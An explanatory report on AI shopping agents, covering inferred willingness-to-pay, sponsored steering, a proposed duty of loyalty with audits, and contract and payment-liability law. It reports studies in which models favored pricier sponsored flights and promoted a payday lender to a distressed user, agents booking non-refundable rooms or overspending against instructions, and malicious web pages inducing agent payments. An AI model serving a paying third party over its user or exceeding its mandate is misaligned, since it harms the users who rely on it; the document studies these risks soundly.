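The agents kept a secret number hidden fairly well, but the way they shopped revealed how much a customer could afford. The student's agent expressed concern about a $40 difference, while the audiophile's asked about driver impedance. Removing every mention of the customer's job, lifestyle and possessions from the conversations barely helped, and the estimates still rose by 93 cents per dollar.

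Nobody in the experiment paid more as a result, since the sales agent had instructions to be honest and never saw the estimates. The customers were invented, so the "true" maximum was only what the researchers thought such a person would pay. Claude Haiku 4.5 played every part, so one copy of the model may have recognized a stereotype that another copy was acting out, and real graduate students vary more than that. But a real merchant could improve its guesses by comparing them with thousands of completed sales.

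This leak matters only if the merchant can change its price or offer for each customer. Alavi and Nozari argue that no privacy instruction can stop it, and they suggest technical fixes such as an intermediary that hides the customer's identity. But their results point to a simpler precaution for haggling, which is to give the agent a budget and a list of requirements but no personal background. The agent will then know less about the user's taste, which is a bigger drawback when buying a sofa than a plane ticket.

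### When the provider has a stake

In all these experiments, the agent was trying to help its user. Bansal and colleagues attribute the losses in their market to agents' mistakes, not to misaligned incentives. When the agent's provider earns money from merchants, misaligned incentives can also cause losses.

Models respond to advertising differently depending on where it comes from. In the mock shop, a "Sponsored" badge reduced an item's chance of selection from 10% to between 7.9% and 8.9%. Sponsorship has the opposite effect when it is part of the model's own instructions. Shopifreaks' *AI shopping agents tend to push pricier sponsored options* (2026) reports on a study from Princeton and the University of Washington that tested 23 models on flight booking. Fifteen favored a more expensive sponsored flight more than half the time.

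*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa et al., 2026) repeated the test with ten open models and two older OpenAI models. Although the sponsored flight cost roughly twice as much as the alternative and the instructions contained only a soft hint about the sponsor, the open models recommended it 46.9% of the time and the OpenAI models 53.0%. When the user asked for a neutral comparison table first, these rates fell to 1.0% and zero.

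Asking for a table is easy, but the user has to know to do it. A table also can't help if merchants pay to be included in the search results, because it will then compare only the merchants that paid. Some recommendations do more harm than an expensive flight. In all 200 trials of another test, the two OpenAI models promoted a payday lender to a user in financial distress. Maier and colleagues don't expect better-informed users or price-comparison sites to prevent that.

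How tempted a provider is to let its agent favor sellers who pay depends on its business. OpenAI takes no cut of ChatGPT Wallet purchases at launch, according to Wagman, who adds that business models evolve. Google and Meta earn most of their revenue from advertising. Amazon sells its own goods next to those of other merchants, who pay it fees. These three companies have a reason to let their agents favor whoever pays, though this doesn't prove that any of the agents do.

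A small fee is enough to change a recommendation. Suppose two refundable rooms suit the user equally well and each is worth $450 to her. Room A costs $365, and its hotel pays the provider nothing. Room B costs $375, and its hotel pays the provider a 4% fee, or $15. The provider has tuned its agent to rank rooms by

score = value to the user − price + w × fee

where w is the weight the agent gives to the provider's income.

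| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $365 | $375 |
| Fee to the provider | $0 | $15 |
| Score if the agent ignores fees (w = 0) | 85 | 75 |
| Score if fees count in full (w = 1) | 85 | 90 |

For any w above two-thirds, the agent books Room B and the user pays $10 more than she had to. The room is refundable, under $400 and as described, so her wallet, her card issuer and the hotel all approve the purchase, and she is unlikely ever to find out that she overpaid.

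If w is 1, the user never loses more on an order than the provider gains in fees. The company that buys $10,000 of office supplies a month could still lose $400 this way, more than the $290 that mistakes, checks and missed bargains cost it under selective review. If w is higher, it could lose more.

If every hotel paid the same 4%, most of the bias between hotels would disappear, because steering the user from Room A to Room B would earn the provider only 40 cents more. But the provider would still earn at least $14.60 from either booking, and nothing if the agent suggested she stay with her sister.

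### A duty of loyalty

Wagman proposes a duty of loyalty for consumer agents, modeled on financial regulators' rules for brokers and advisers. In the United States, for example, a broker who recommends an investment to an ordinary customer may not put the firm's interests ahead of the customer's. She wants enforceable standards for whose interests agents serve, how they disclose paid influence, and how an outsider can verify that an agent followed its user's mandate.

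For the hotel booking, the duty could require w to be zero. The agent would have to choose as if no hotel paid, although the provider could still collect its $15 when the paying hotel was the better choice. The provider would also have to tell the user about the fee and keep a record of the rooms the agent considered and how much the provider would have earned from each. The duty could be extended to forbid the provider from selling merchants its estimate of how much the user is willing to spend.

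An agent can be loyal to its user but still incompetent. It might accept the first offer it gets or believe a false claim of a Michelin award. Preventing those mistakes takes a separate duty of care, which brokers also have.

A provider's ordinary business data can't show whether its agent serves the customer's interests. *TourMart* (2026), which presents a tool for auditing travel agents built on language models, explains that companies usually test a new version by checking whether more travelers book. But a message that steers travelers to an unsuitable trip with a higher commission can raise bookings as much as one that finds them a better trip. Companies also write internal rules, such as not mentioning high-commission options first, but outsiders can't inspect these rules, and they can stop working without anyone noticing when the model changes.

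An auditor could instead run an experiment like the mock shop's, sending the agent the same request many times and changing only which of two equally good hotels pays the fee, to see whether the bookings change. If Claude Sonnet 4 treated a 4% fee like a 4% discount, the choice model implies that the paying hotel would get 51.7% of the bookings instead of 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that shift, the auditor would need about 7,000 trials, nearly twice as many as the mock shop ran for each model. A larger bias would take far fewer trials to detect.

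She would need the provider's cooperation, since only the provider can change the fees shown to its agent. She would also have to work quickly, because models are withdrawn. When Maier and colleagues repeated the sponsored-flight test, only two of the original 23 models were still available.

### Would it work?

One objection is cost. The audit itself would cost only about $1,800 for 7,000 trials, at the 26 cents per trial that GPT-6.1 Sol's payment tasks cost in the Agent Money Benchmark. The larger cost is the income a provider loses when it can no longer sell its agent's recommendations, and it will probably recover some of that by raising subscription prices. Users would then pay openly for what they might otherwise have paid through more expensive hotel rooms. This suits someone who spends $10,000 a month through an agent better than someone who uses one only for small household orders.

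Enforcing the rule that w must be zero doesn't require a regulator to decide which purchase was best for the user. The regulator compares the agent's choice with the choice the same agent would have made if nobody had paid. This answers another objection, that "the user's best interest" is too vague to enforce. The people who judged Shimizu and colleagues' shopping cases often disagreed about whether an agent should buy, so a regulator can hardly decide which of forty hotels was best. The rule is harder to apply when a provider sells from its own shop, because there may be no fee to remove. An auditor could still swap the sellers' names on two identical listings and see whether the agent follows the provider's brand. Neither test would detect a provider that leaves non-paying merchants out of the search, so the duty would have to cover the shortlist too.

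Disclosure is the weakest part of the proposal. *TourMart* describes the usual disclosure as a short banner on every message, which product teams have reason to make as inconspicuous as possible while the text beside it still steers the traveler. When an agent buys without asking, the user may never see a banner.

Disclosure would be more useful if software could read it. If the cart listed the provider's fee in a separate field, the user's wallet could require her approval for any purchase that earned the provider money when a cheaper room also met her conditions. For purchases she approves herself, the screen could show "This hotel pays us $15. A similar room costs $10 less." Most people would read that, so a provider that wants the $15 is unlikely to display it unless it has to.

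## When an agent's order binds a person or company

The first question in a dispute over the $380 room is whether the user bought it, though she will probably start with the payment because she wants her money back. If she did buy the room, she owes the hotel $380 under a contract, and reversing the card charge doesn't by itself cancel that debt. Otherwise, the hotel has no right to the money, even if the payment went through.

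She may still be bound by the purchase, even though she never saw the hotel's website or its no-refund clause and had asked for something else. People have long bought things through assistants and brokers, and courts have rules for when a buyer must accept a purchase that someone else made badly.

### If the agent were a human assistant

American courts often follow the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's summary of case law. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz explains the Restatement's main rules in a guide to responsibility for AI agents. An agency relationship arises when a principal shows that she wants someone to act for her and under her control, and that person agrees. His actions then bind her if he had actual or apparent authority, or if she later approves them.

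Actual authority comes from what the principal tells the agent, or from her habit of letting him do a certain kind of job. Under section 2.01, it covers an action if the agent "reasonably believes" the principal wants him to take it. An assistant whose boss asked for a refundable room under $400 can't reasonably believe she wants a non-refundable one, so he has no actual authority to book it.

Apparent authority protects a merchant who reasonably believes that the assistant may act for the principal. Under section 2.03, that belief must be "traceable to the principal's manifestations", so the assistant's own claim to have authority isn't enough. Suppose the assistant has booked the principal into the same hotel five times, sometimes at the non-refundable rate, and she has always paid. Her conduct gives the hotel good reason to trust him, and her private instruction about refunds doesn't weaken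 the hotel's claim if the hotel never saw it. The argument for apparent authority is weaker at a hotel that doesn't know her, because it has only a name and card number that the assistant supplied.

Approving an agent's order after the fact is called ratification. If a traveler reads the confirmation email for a room her agent booked, sees "non-refundable" and keeps the room, she has probably ratified the booking and can't reject it when her trip is canceled. If she never opened the email, the hotel will find ratification harder to prove, since it normally requires knowledge of the important facts. Nor can she keep the room and reject only the non-refundable clause, because ratification covers the whole booking. Anyone who lets an agent make bookings should therefore read the confirmation the same day.

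### Why the law treats software as a tool

These rules don't apply directly to an AI agent, because an agent in the legal sense must be a person or an organization that can hold rights and owe duties. A comment in the Restatement classifies computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". On this view, the user booked the room herself, using the AI agent as a tool.

That can leave her worse off than if she had employed a careless assistant, because she could have argued that the assistant exceeded his authority. She cannot argue this about a tool, which has no authority, so she has to rely on the law of mistake. That law seldom helps a buyer when the seller had no reason to notice anything wrong.

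The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz expects courts to borrow from agency law anyway and ask whether the person or company that deployed the agent authorized what it did. The deployer's commands and settings would be evidence of express authority, and a history of letting the agent do similar tasks without intervening could imply authority. Under that approach, the word "refundable" would matter again. The firm considers the consumer's position unsettled, including whether she has received notice of terms that only her agent opened.

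A judge could also treat the provider as the user's agent, since the provider is a company. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California allowed discrimination claims to proceed on the theory that a supplier of applicant-screening software had acted as an agent of the employers using it. The applicants in that case are suing the supplier, so it is only weak evidence of how a judge would treat a hotel booking.

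Merchants are responsible for their own software too. A Canadian tribunal held an airline liable for its chatbot's wrong statements about bereavement fares and rejected the argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. If a hotel's chatbot tells the user's agent that cancellation is free, the hotel will struggle to disown that statement.

### An American statute from 1999

Every American state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, whose drafters had contracts between programs in mind. The Act calls such a program an "electronic agent", meaning an automated tool rather than an agent in the Restatement's sense. Under section 14, the programs of two parties can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions" or the resulting terms. The no-refund clause can therefore still apply even if no person read it,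 though ordinary contract law decides which terms apply.

Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person "if it was the act of the person", and the user or the hotel can use any kind of evidence to show whether it was. This is easy when the user admits that she sent her agent to find a room, but harder when a thief may have taken control of the agent.

Section 10 gives an individual the right to undo a mistake she makes while dealing with somebody else's electronic agent, if that agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. Typically, she types 11 instead of 1 on a website without a confirmation page. She has to report the mistake promptly, take reasonable steps to return what she received, and not have benefited from it.

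The hotel guest would have trouble using this right, because it applies to "an error made by the individual" and the error here was her program's. She could fairly reply that if the program's act counts as hers, its error should too. That probably wouldn't help her, since most booking sites show the order before the final click and her agent could have gone back. The right was designed for people shopping by hand on badly built sites, and it does little for someone whose agent ignores a well-built site's warnings.

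Another rule in section 10 may be more useful. If both sides have agreed on a security procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it, the side that followed it may undo an error that the procedure would have caught. If the hotel had agreed to check AP2 mandates for a refund condition but skipped the check, the user could argue that this rule lets her undo the booking. But section 10 applies to errors in a transmission between the parties, and a judge might decide that a bad choice of room isn't that kind of error.

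### The United Nations model law

In July 2024 the United Nations' trade-law commission, known as UNCITRAL, adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which it later published with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025). A model law binds no one until a country enacts it, but more than 90 countries have enacted UNCITRAL's earlier model law on electronic commerce.

Article 5 prevents a court from rejecting a contract solely because no human reviewed it. Article 7 lets the parties agree on a procedure for attributing automated actions. If they haven't, an action is attributed "to the person who uses the system for that purpose". The guide's factors for identifying that person include who deployed the system, who controlled how it operated and who benefited. In the hotel case, the user sent the agent to find her a room. She shares control with the provider, but the other factors point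 to her. She can't avoid attribution by showing that she didn't know about each step, or "on the sole ground that the outcome was unexpected".

Other law, including Article 8 in countries that choose to enact it, determines whether the user must pay. Article 8 prevents the other party from relying on an automated action if the user could not reasonably have expected the action and the other party knew, or should have known, that she didn't expect it.

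The hotel guest might satisfy the first condition, since she asked for a refundable room. But under permissive instructions, the models in Shimizu and colleagues' experiment seldom refrained from booking non-refundable rooms. As such mistakes become widely known, users will find it harder to call them unexpected.

She would fail the second condition in any case, because the hotel saw somebody choose its cheaper rate, as guests do every day. If her agent had booked forty rooms for one guest on one night, the hotel should have suspected a fault. Article 8 therefore helps more with absurd orders than with bad but plausible ones.

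The parties can also agree that Article 8 won't apply, so a hotel could put a waiver in the terms that the agent accepts, unless consumer law forbids it. This freedom is more useful between companies. For example, a hotel chain and a corporate customer could agree that only orders with a signed mandate count as the customer's. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft of standard terms for such contracts. The European Law Institute (ELI), the non-profit organization behind the project, had not yet approved the May 2026 draft.

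### European proposals for consumers

The European Law Institute began with a strict rule in its *Guiding Principles for Automated Decision-Making in the EU* (2022): an automated decision "shall be attributed to the operator". The hotel guest is her agent's operator, so the booking would be attributed to her.

The European Law Institute's *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts*, adopted in 2025, give consumers more protection than its earlier rules. They cover both the supply of the assistant and the purchases it helps to make. According to *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II*, Article 6 requires suppliers to let consumers confirm or object to what the assistant does, or opt out entirely. Article 22 limits how far the assistant's actions are attributed to the consumer.

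If the guest's agent had shown her a screen that said "non-refundable, $380" and she had confirmed it, she would have little ground for complaint. A chance to object would help only if she noticed the problem in time. Article 22 matters most when she neither confirmed the terms nor noticed the problem in time, because under it some of an assistant's actions may not count as hers.

It is hard to decide how far such a limit should go. If the law released the guest whenever her agent ignored an instruction, the hotel would be left with an empty room because of an instruction it had no way of seeing. Hotels would then demand signed proof of what each guest wanted, or turn agents away. The model rules also cover suppliers' liability to third parties, which could shift some of the loss to the company that supplied the agent. But consumers can't rely on these rules until a legislature adopts them.

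### Whose knowledge counts

A buyer can sometimes escape a mistaken contract if the seller knew about the mistake, but this rule is hard to apply when both sides use software. The best-known judgment on this is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran an exchange where programs traded cryptocurrencies. B2C2 traded there with software that its director, Maxime Boonen, had designed almost alone. The software calculated its prices from other traders' orders. Boonen gave it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency, so that it could still run when there were no orders.

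In April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its own trading program, which could then no longer read prices from other exchanges. Orders on Quoine's exchange became scarce. Quoine's software calculated that two customers might be unable to repay ether they had borrowed, and it bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's fallback price. In 13 trades, B2C2 received some 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin at the market rate of about 0.04 bitcoin per ether. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

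Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because the customers believed they were buying at roughly the market price. In Singapore, a contract is void if one party is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knows about the mistake. Judges can also set a contract aside if the other party should have known and behaved unconscionably. But nobody at B2C2 knew about these trades until after they happened.

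The majority decided that with a deterministic program, the relevant knowledge is the programmer's, from the time he writes the program until the contract is formed. They asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would accept his fallback price, and whether he had set it to exploit such mistakes. The trial judge had found that he chose the price mainly to protect his firm against unexpected events, so B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract. The majority added that the customers were mistaken about whether the exchange would work properly, not about a term of the trades.

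Jonathan Mance, one of the five judges, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances of the trades would think. Boonen himself wrote in an email the next morning, "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance called computers "outworkers, not overlords" and would have let Quoine undo the trades, partly because no third party had yet acquired an interest in the bitcoin.

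### When nobody wrote the decision rule

The majority's method works only if a programmer chose the rule, but nobody chose the rule by which a language model prefers a cheaper room to a refundable one. The provider's engineers trained the model without thinking about this hotel, and the user gave it a one-sentence instruction. The trial judge in Quoine expected the law to develop for artificial intelligence, and *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* examines how Singapore's rules on mistake might apply to it. UNCITRAL considered guidance on how to establish a user's state of mind from a system's design and the circumstances in which she used it, but eventually left the matter to judges.

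Part of the majority's reasoning still applies, because it also covers what the person running the program knows. Suppose a hotel lists a $380 room at $3.80 by mistake, and a user has told her agent to look for pricing errors and book before hotels can fix them. She is like a programmer who writes a program to exploit such mistakes. A judge can infer her knowledge from the instruction without understanding how the model works.

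The case is harder if the user asked only for the cheapest room, but her agent wrote in its log, "This is probably a pricing error, so book quickly." No human knew of the mistake, so she keeps the room on a literal reading of the majority's test. That would reward people for not checking what their agents do. Mance's test works better here, since anyone who saw a $3.80 room would recognize the error. But it also makes ordinary bargains less certain, because a $190 room might be a mistake or a sale.

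When the agent books the $380 non-refundable room, the user is the mistaken party. Her first difficulty is showing that the mistake was about a term of the contract. It was if the agent misread the listing and treated the room as refundable. But if the agent read the clause correctly and prioritized price, it was wrong only about what she wanted.

She would then have to show that the hotel knew of her mistake. Many guests choose the cheaper rate deliberately, so neither the hotel's programmer nor a reasonable hotelier would take her booking for an error. But if the hotel had designed its page to show the no-refund clause to people and hide it from software, she could win even under the majority's test, because the programmer would have set out to exploit this mistake.

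### When one person pays and another runs the agent

So far the user has been both funder and operator. When these are different people, the buyer is normally the operator, because she uses the agent to make purchases. UNCITRAL notes that she may be using it on behalf of someone else and leaves that question to agency law. The funder becomes the buyer if the operator was authorized to buy for him, or if he led the merchant to believe she was, but not merely because he supplied the money.

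| Arrangement | Likely buyer | What the funder can lose |
|---|---|---|
| A donor gives money outright to the operator | The operator | The gift |
| An investor buys shares in a company that runs the agent | The company | The investment |
| A travel agency uses an AI agent to book in a client's name | The client, if the agency had actual or apparent authority | The price of the trip |
| Friends pool money, run the agent together and share the profits | All of them, probably as partners | Possibly more than they paid in |

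Suppose a donor puts $5,000 into an agent's wallet, and the agent orders $6,000 of posters on credit. The printer can pursue the operator, but not the donor, for the remaining $1,000. If the donor had given the money only for computing, the operator might have to repay him. The printer could still keep what it had received, as long as it didn't know about the condition.

In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot created by Andy Ayrey. If this was an unconditional gift, the buyer of anything the money later paid for would be Ayrey, or any company he had set up to hold the money and run the chatbot, rather than Andreessen. This would be true even if the chatbot proposed every purchase.

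The travel agency's client may be better protected than someone who runs her own AI agent, because the agency is a company and so can be an agent in the legal sense. If the agency's software books a non-refundable room against the client's instructions, she can argue that the agency exceeded its authority. If she succeeds, the hotel can usually claim against the agency, because someone who makes a contract in another's name implicitly promises that he has authority to do so.

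An AI agent can't be the buyer, because a buyer has to be able to own the goods, owe the price and go to court if something goes wrong. A program with the key to a digital wallet can move the money in it but can't own that money. UNCITRAL describes automated systems as "tools with no independent will or legal personality". If the agent were the only buyer, a merchant who delivered on credit would have nobody to sue, and nobody could demand a replacement for faulty goods.

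A legislature could give AI agents legal personality, but unless it also required them to hold enough money, operators could use them to escape debts. An operator who wants to limit her losses can already form a company and have it run the agent.

The most awkward case is an operator who launches an agent, then stops supervising it and no longer benefits from it, while strangers keep adding money to its wallet. She may have given up control, but she deployed the agent, and she has a stronger link to its purchases than donors who can't direct it. A merchant who can't identify the operator should ask for payment in advance.

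### A merchant's right to refuse agents

A merchant can avoid many of these questions by refusing to deal with agents. Sellers are generally free to choose their customers, within the limits of discrimination and competition law. The UNCITRAL model law doesn't require anyone to use automated contracting, and it allows a contract to require a human to carry out a particular step.

Amazon has also used computer-crime law against Perplexity, whose shopping agent, Comet, logged into customers' Amazon accounts at their direction to browse and buy. According to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, a federal court in California granted a preliminary injunction against Comet on 9 March 2026. The court found that Amazon was likely to succeed under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. Comet had entered "with the Amazon user's permission but without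 authorization by Amazon". The court relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision that a platform can revoke a third party's access even when users have shared their passwords. The case then went to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that had decided *Power Ventures*.

If this reasoning stands, a user can authorize an agent to spend her money but can't give it permission to enter a shop's private pages. Amazon could exclude any outside agent, including Meta's Muse, from customers' accounts. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz accepts that platforms have good reasons to control access, such as preventing fraud, but warns that they could also block agents to protect their advertising business. The firm adds that the district court barely considered the effects on competition and consumer choice.

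*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) argues that a user should have a limited right to let an automated proxy do what she may already do by hand in her own account. The proxy would act in her name, and she could revoke its permission at any time. The right wouldn't cover bypassing security controls or collecting other people's data.

Their case rests on a model in which the user, the agent's provider and the platform each invest before they bargain over the gains. If the platform can block the agent at will, it can wait until the other two have spent money on making the agent work, then demand a share. The user and provider foresee this and invest too little. If the user has an unconditional right to delegate, the provider invests too little in safety, because some of the harm from a badly behaved agent falls on the platform and other people.

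Zhang and Xu therefore propose certifying agents. A platform would have to admit an agent that met standards for user authorization, security, record-keeping and the number of requests it makes, but could refuse any others. In their simulations, this arrangement can do better than giving either side full control. They chose the numbers to illustrate the model, so the simulations don't show how large the benefit would be at Amazon.

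If certification cost too much, it would exclude small providers almost as effectively as Amazon's veto, while a lax standard would leave shops exposed to fraud and overloaded websites. A good standard could also help with the contract question by requiring a certified agent to show the hotel its user's conditions. The hotel would then know that she wanted a refundable room, and could hardly claim to have been misled when she rejected the non-refundable one.

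Certification wouldn't oblige Amazon to complete every sale. The proposed right covers only what the user could already do herself, so Amazon may cancel her agent's order whenever it could cancel the same order placed by hand.

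## Who bears the loss on a disputed payment

How much a hotel guest can recover on a disputed payment depends on what went wrong and how she paid, since debit cards, credit cards, bank transfers and stablecoins have different rules. She can sometimes get her money back through her card issuer even if her contract with the hotel is valid, and she can lose money to a thief even though she agreed to nothing. Three examples show what can go wrong. In the hotel case, her agent books a non-refundable room for $380 when she asked for a refundable one, and her trip is then cancelled. In the stolen-card case, a thief uses her payment details to book himself a $380 room. In the breached-limit case, her agent pays $430 although she told it to spend at most $400.

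### American debit cards

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 protects American consumers when money leaves their bank accounts electronically, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets out the details in Regulation E. Under the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a transfer is unauthorized if a person other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it.

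The thief's booking is clearly an unauthorized transfer. *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, in the eCFR, the government's online copy of federal regulations, limits the user's loss according to how soon she tells her bank. If she reports a stolen card within two business days of learning about the theft, she loses at most $50. Suppose she learns on Monday that the card is gone, and the thief books a $380 room that day and another at the same price on Friday. If she waits until the following Monday to call, she can lose $430, which is $50 for the first room plus the full price of the second, provided the bank shows that a prompt call would have prevented the second booking. The most she can lose by calling late is $500.

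That cap doesn't protect someone who ignores her statements. She has 60 days after the bank sends a statement to report an unauthorized transfer on it. After that, she can lose the money from any later transfers that a report would have stopped. If a thief takes $10 a day and she reports the theft 100 days after the statement, the last 40 days can cost her another $400. A user whose agent makes many small purchases could easily overlook such charges. If she reports promptly, she will often lose nothing, since banks such as Wells Fargo promise not to hold customers responsible for unauthorized card transactions.

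The rules protect the user much less when the agent itself makes the purchase, because she gave it the card. Regulation E's definition of an unauthorized transfer excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave her card, code or other means of access, unless she has told the bank that this person's transfers "are no longer authorized". Under the official commentary, the consumer is "fully liable" for transfers by someone who exceeds the authority she gave, such as a family member or co-worker. By the same reasoning, the user is liable for the $430 payment, and her bank doesn't have to ask about her $400 limit.

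Telling the bank protects her only against later payments. If she notifies the bank on Wednesday and the agent pays for another room on Thursday, the Thursday payment is unauthorized. She can give notice by phone, in person or in writing. Deleting the agent's app or telling the provider to stop does not count as notice to the bank.

These rules are hard to apply to AI agents because Regulation E defines a person as a natural person or an organization, and an agent is neither. The user bears the loss under either of two possible readings. The person who received the card could be the agent's provider, in which case the exclusion applies, or a court could treat the agent as the user's tool, in which case she made the transfer herself.

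Lawyers disagree about how well this protects banks. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a guide by the law firm Goodwin, describes disputes between users and their banks as largely settled, with the user responsible. Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, warns that agents could dramatically increase what banks owe. A customer who argues that the exclusion can't apply to her agent because it isn't a person would defeat her own claim, since the definition only covers transfers initiated by a "person other than the consumer". Goodwin's reading is closer to the text, at least when the agent uses access that the user gave it.

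It is harder to tell whether a payment is unauthorized when a criminal works through the agent. The commentary treats a transfer as unauthorized if someone obtained the card or code from the consumer through fraud or robbery, so the user should have the usual protection if a thief extracts her card number from the agent. But if a criminal uses a malicious web page to get the agent to pay, the criminal never holds the card, and the payment comes from the agent the user authorized.

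Regulation E does not help the user in the hotel case. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution Procedures and Consumer Liability Limits for Unauthorized Electronic Fund Transfers* lists the errors a bank must investigate, including unauthorized transfers, transfers of the wrong amount and bookkeeping mistakes, but not complaints about what the money bought. The user has a slightly better argument about the $430 if she set her $400 limit with the bank itself, because a bank that ignores its customer's instruction has arguably made an incorrect transfer.

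*The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an analysis by the law firm FBT Gibbons, calls this a gap that no regulator has yet addressed. The CFPB could explain how its definitions apply to software, but it couldn't drop the exclusion for people who were given the card, because that exclusion is in the Act itself, which the National Law Review quotes.

Banks are adding terms about AI agents to their contracts. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) announces terms on third-party AI tools that took effect on 24 November. The terms make customers responsible for what their agents do with their money, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026). This mostly repeats existing law on an agent's own mistakes. If a thief makes the transfer, a contract can lower the customer's liability below the limits in Regulation E but can't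 raise it above them.

### American credit cards

Under the Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z, which cover consumer credit cards, a thief's booking again costs the user at most $50, and usually nothing. If the agent breaches the user's limit, she has no more protection than a debit card user. Goodwin explains that a credit card payment counts as authorized if whoever initiated it had actual, implied or apparent authority, which arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions. When the user registers her card with the agent, she gives the issuer and the hotel reason to believe that it may buy things for her, and neither can see a limit that she typed into a chat.

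Neglect can also create apparent authority. In *Minskoff v. American Express* (1996), an employee obtained a company card by fraud and used it for months. A federal appeals court held that the company's failure to read its statements could give the employee apparent authority for later charges. A user who never checks what her AI agent buys runs a similar risk.

In the hotel case, a credit card gives the guest another ground for dispute, because Regulation Z lets a consumer dispute a charge for goods or services that she did not accept or that the merchant did not deliver as agreed. The guest could say that she never accepted a non-refundable room, but on the regulation's wording alone, the hotel should win. It could reply that her agent accepted the room, that the regulation also counts acceptance by a consumer's "designee", and that it held exactly the room the agent ordered.

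In practice, she may do better. According to American Banker's *Agentic AI shopping bots are coming. Banks need to be ready*, she has 60 days from the statement date to dispute the charge and can withhold the disputed amount while the issuer investigates. Goodwin warns merchants that a customer who simply dislikes her agent's choice has an incentive to describe it as a problem with acceptance or delivery. If the issuer credits her account, the merchant usually pays. A record of the terms on the agent's checkout page gives a hotel a good defence, and without it the hotel may lose even if the customer's case is weak.

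A credit card is a better choice than a debit card for an agent, although it doesn't protect the user if the agent exceeds its spending limit. With a debit card, the money has already left the user's account when the dispute begins, and the next charge may take money needed for rent. Kelvin Chen, head of policy at the Consumer Bankers Association, told American Banker that there is "a risk of people losing all of their funds".

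### Business transfers

Regulation E covers only accounts for personal, family or household use. When a company's agent pays by bank transfer, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code governs the payment. Goodwin notes that all 50 states have adopted Article 4A in nearly identical form. Suppose the agent books 100 non-refundable rooms at $380 each for a conference and wires the hotel $38,000.

Under Article 4A, a bank and its customer can agree on a security procedure for checking that payment orders are genuine, such as a code followed by a phone call. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the order generally binds the customer even if nobody there authorized it. So if a thief steals the banking credentials of a company's agent and passes the checks, the company bears the loss unless it proves that the thief got in without help from anyone it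 trusted with payments and without using a source it controlled. The company will struggle to prove this if the credentials came from the server on which its agent runs.

A company can protect itself against an agent that exceeds its spending limit by giving the limit to its bank in writing, as well as to the agent. A limit that exists only in the agent's prompt doesn't provide this protection. To hold the company to an unauthorized order, the bank also has to show that it followed any written instruction restricting which orders it may accept. If the company has told the bank in writing to refuse transfers above $30,000 from the agent's credentials, and the bank sends $38,000, the bank should bear the loss.

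Article 4A doesn't help the company dispute the cancellation terms, because the bank sent the right amount to the right hotel. A wire transfer has no chargeback, so the company has to either persuade the hotel to refund the money or bring a claim against the agent's provider.

### Stablecoins

A user whose agent pays through x402 has even less protection. FBT Gibbons points out that these payments settle instantly and that no one has a right to reverse them. In all three cases, the user bears the loss unless the recipient chooses to send the money back. Many stablecoin issuers can freeze or unwind a payment, but they typically do so only in response to a court order or a request from law enforcement. That may help the victim of a large theft, but not someone who wants $380 back from a hotel.

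Regulation E is unlikely to help either. It protects accounts that a financial institution holds for a consumer, and no institution holds a wallet whose key belongs to the user or her agent. The CFPB proposed in January 2025 to apply the regulation to some digital-currency accounts, but withdrew the proposal that May. A user who pays from such a wallet has to rely on limits that the wallet enforces before a payment goes through.

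### Europe and the United Kingdom

Under the European Union's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), a payment is authorized only if the payer consented to it in the form she agreed with her bank. If she denies consenting, the bank has to prove that it authenticated the payment, and a record that somebody used her card is not always enough. The bank must normally refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day, and can deduct at most €50. She loses this protection if she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. Britain wrote the same rules into its Payment Services Regulations 2017, with a maximum deduction of £35.

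Suppose a guest in Lyon asks for a refundable room under €400, and her agent books a non-refundable one for €380. She let the agent pay, so the payment is authorized and her bank owes her nothing. If the agent pays €430, whether the payment is authorized depends on where she set her limit. If she set it in her bank's app, or signed it in a mandate that the bank recognizes, she never consented to €430 in the agreed form. If she only typed it into a chat, the bank sees valid credentials and no limit. The bank may also accuse her of gross negligence if she pasted her real card number into the chat, because customers have to keep their credentials safe. Using a payment token instead of the card number avoids that accusation.

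Under PSD2, a payer can also ask her bank for a refund within eight weeks if a merchant collects more than she could reasonably have expected and she had not approved the exact amount. This might help a user whose agent pays three times the usual price for detergent, but it doesn't cover unexpected cancellation terms.

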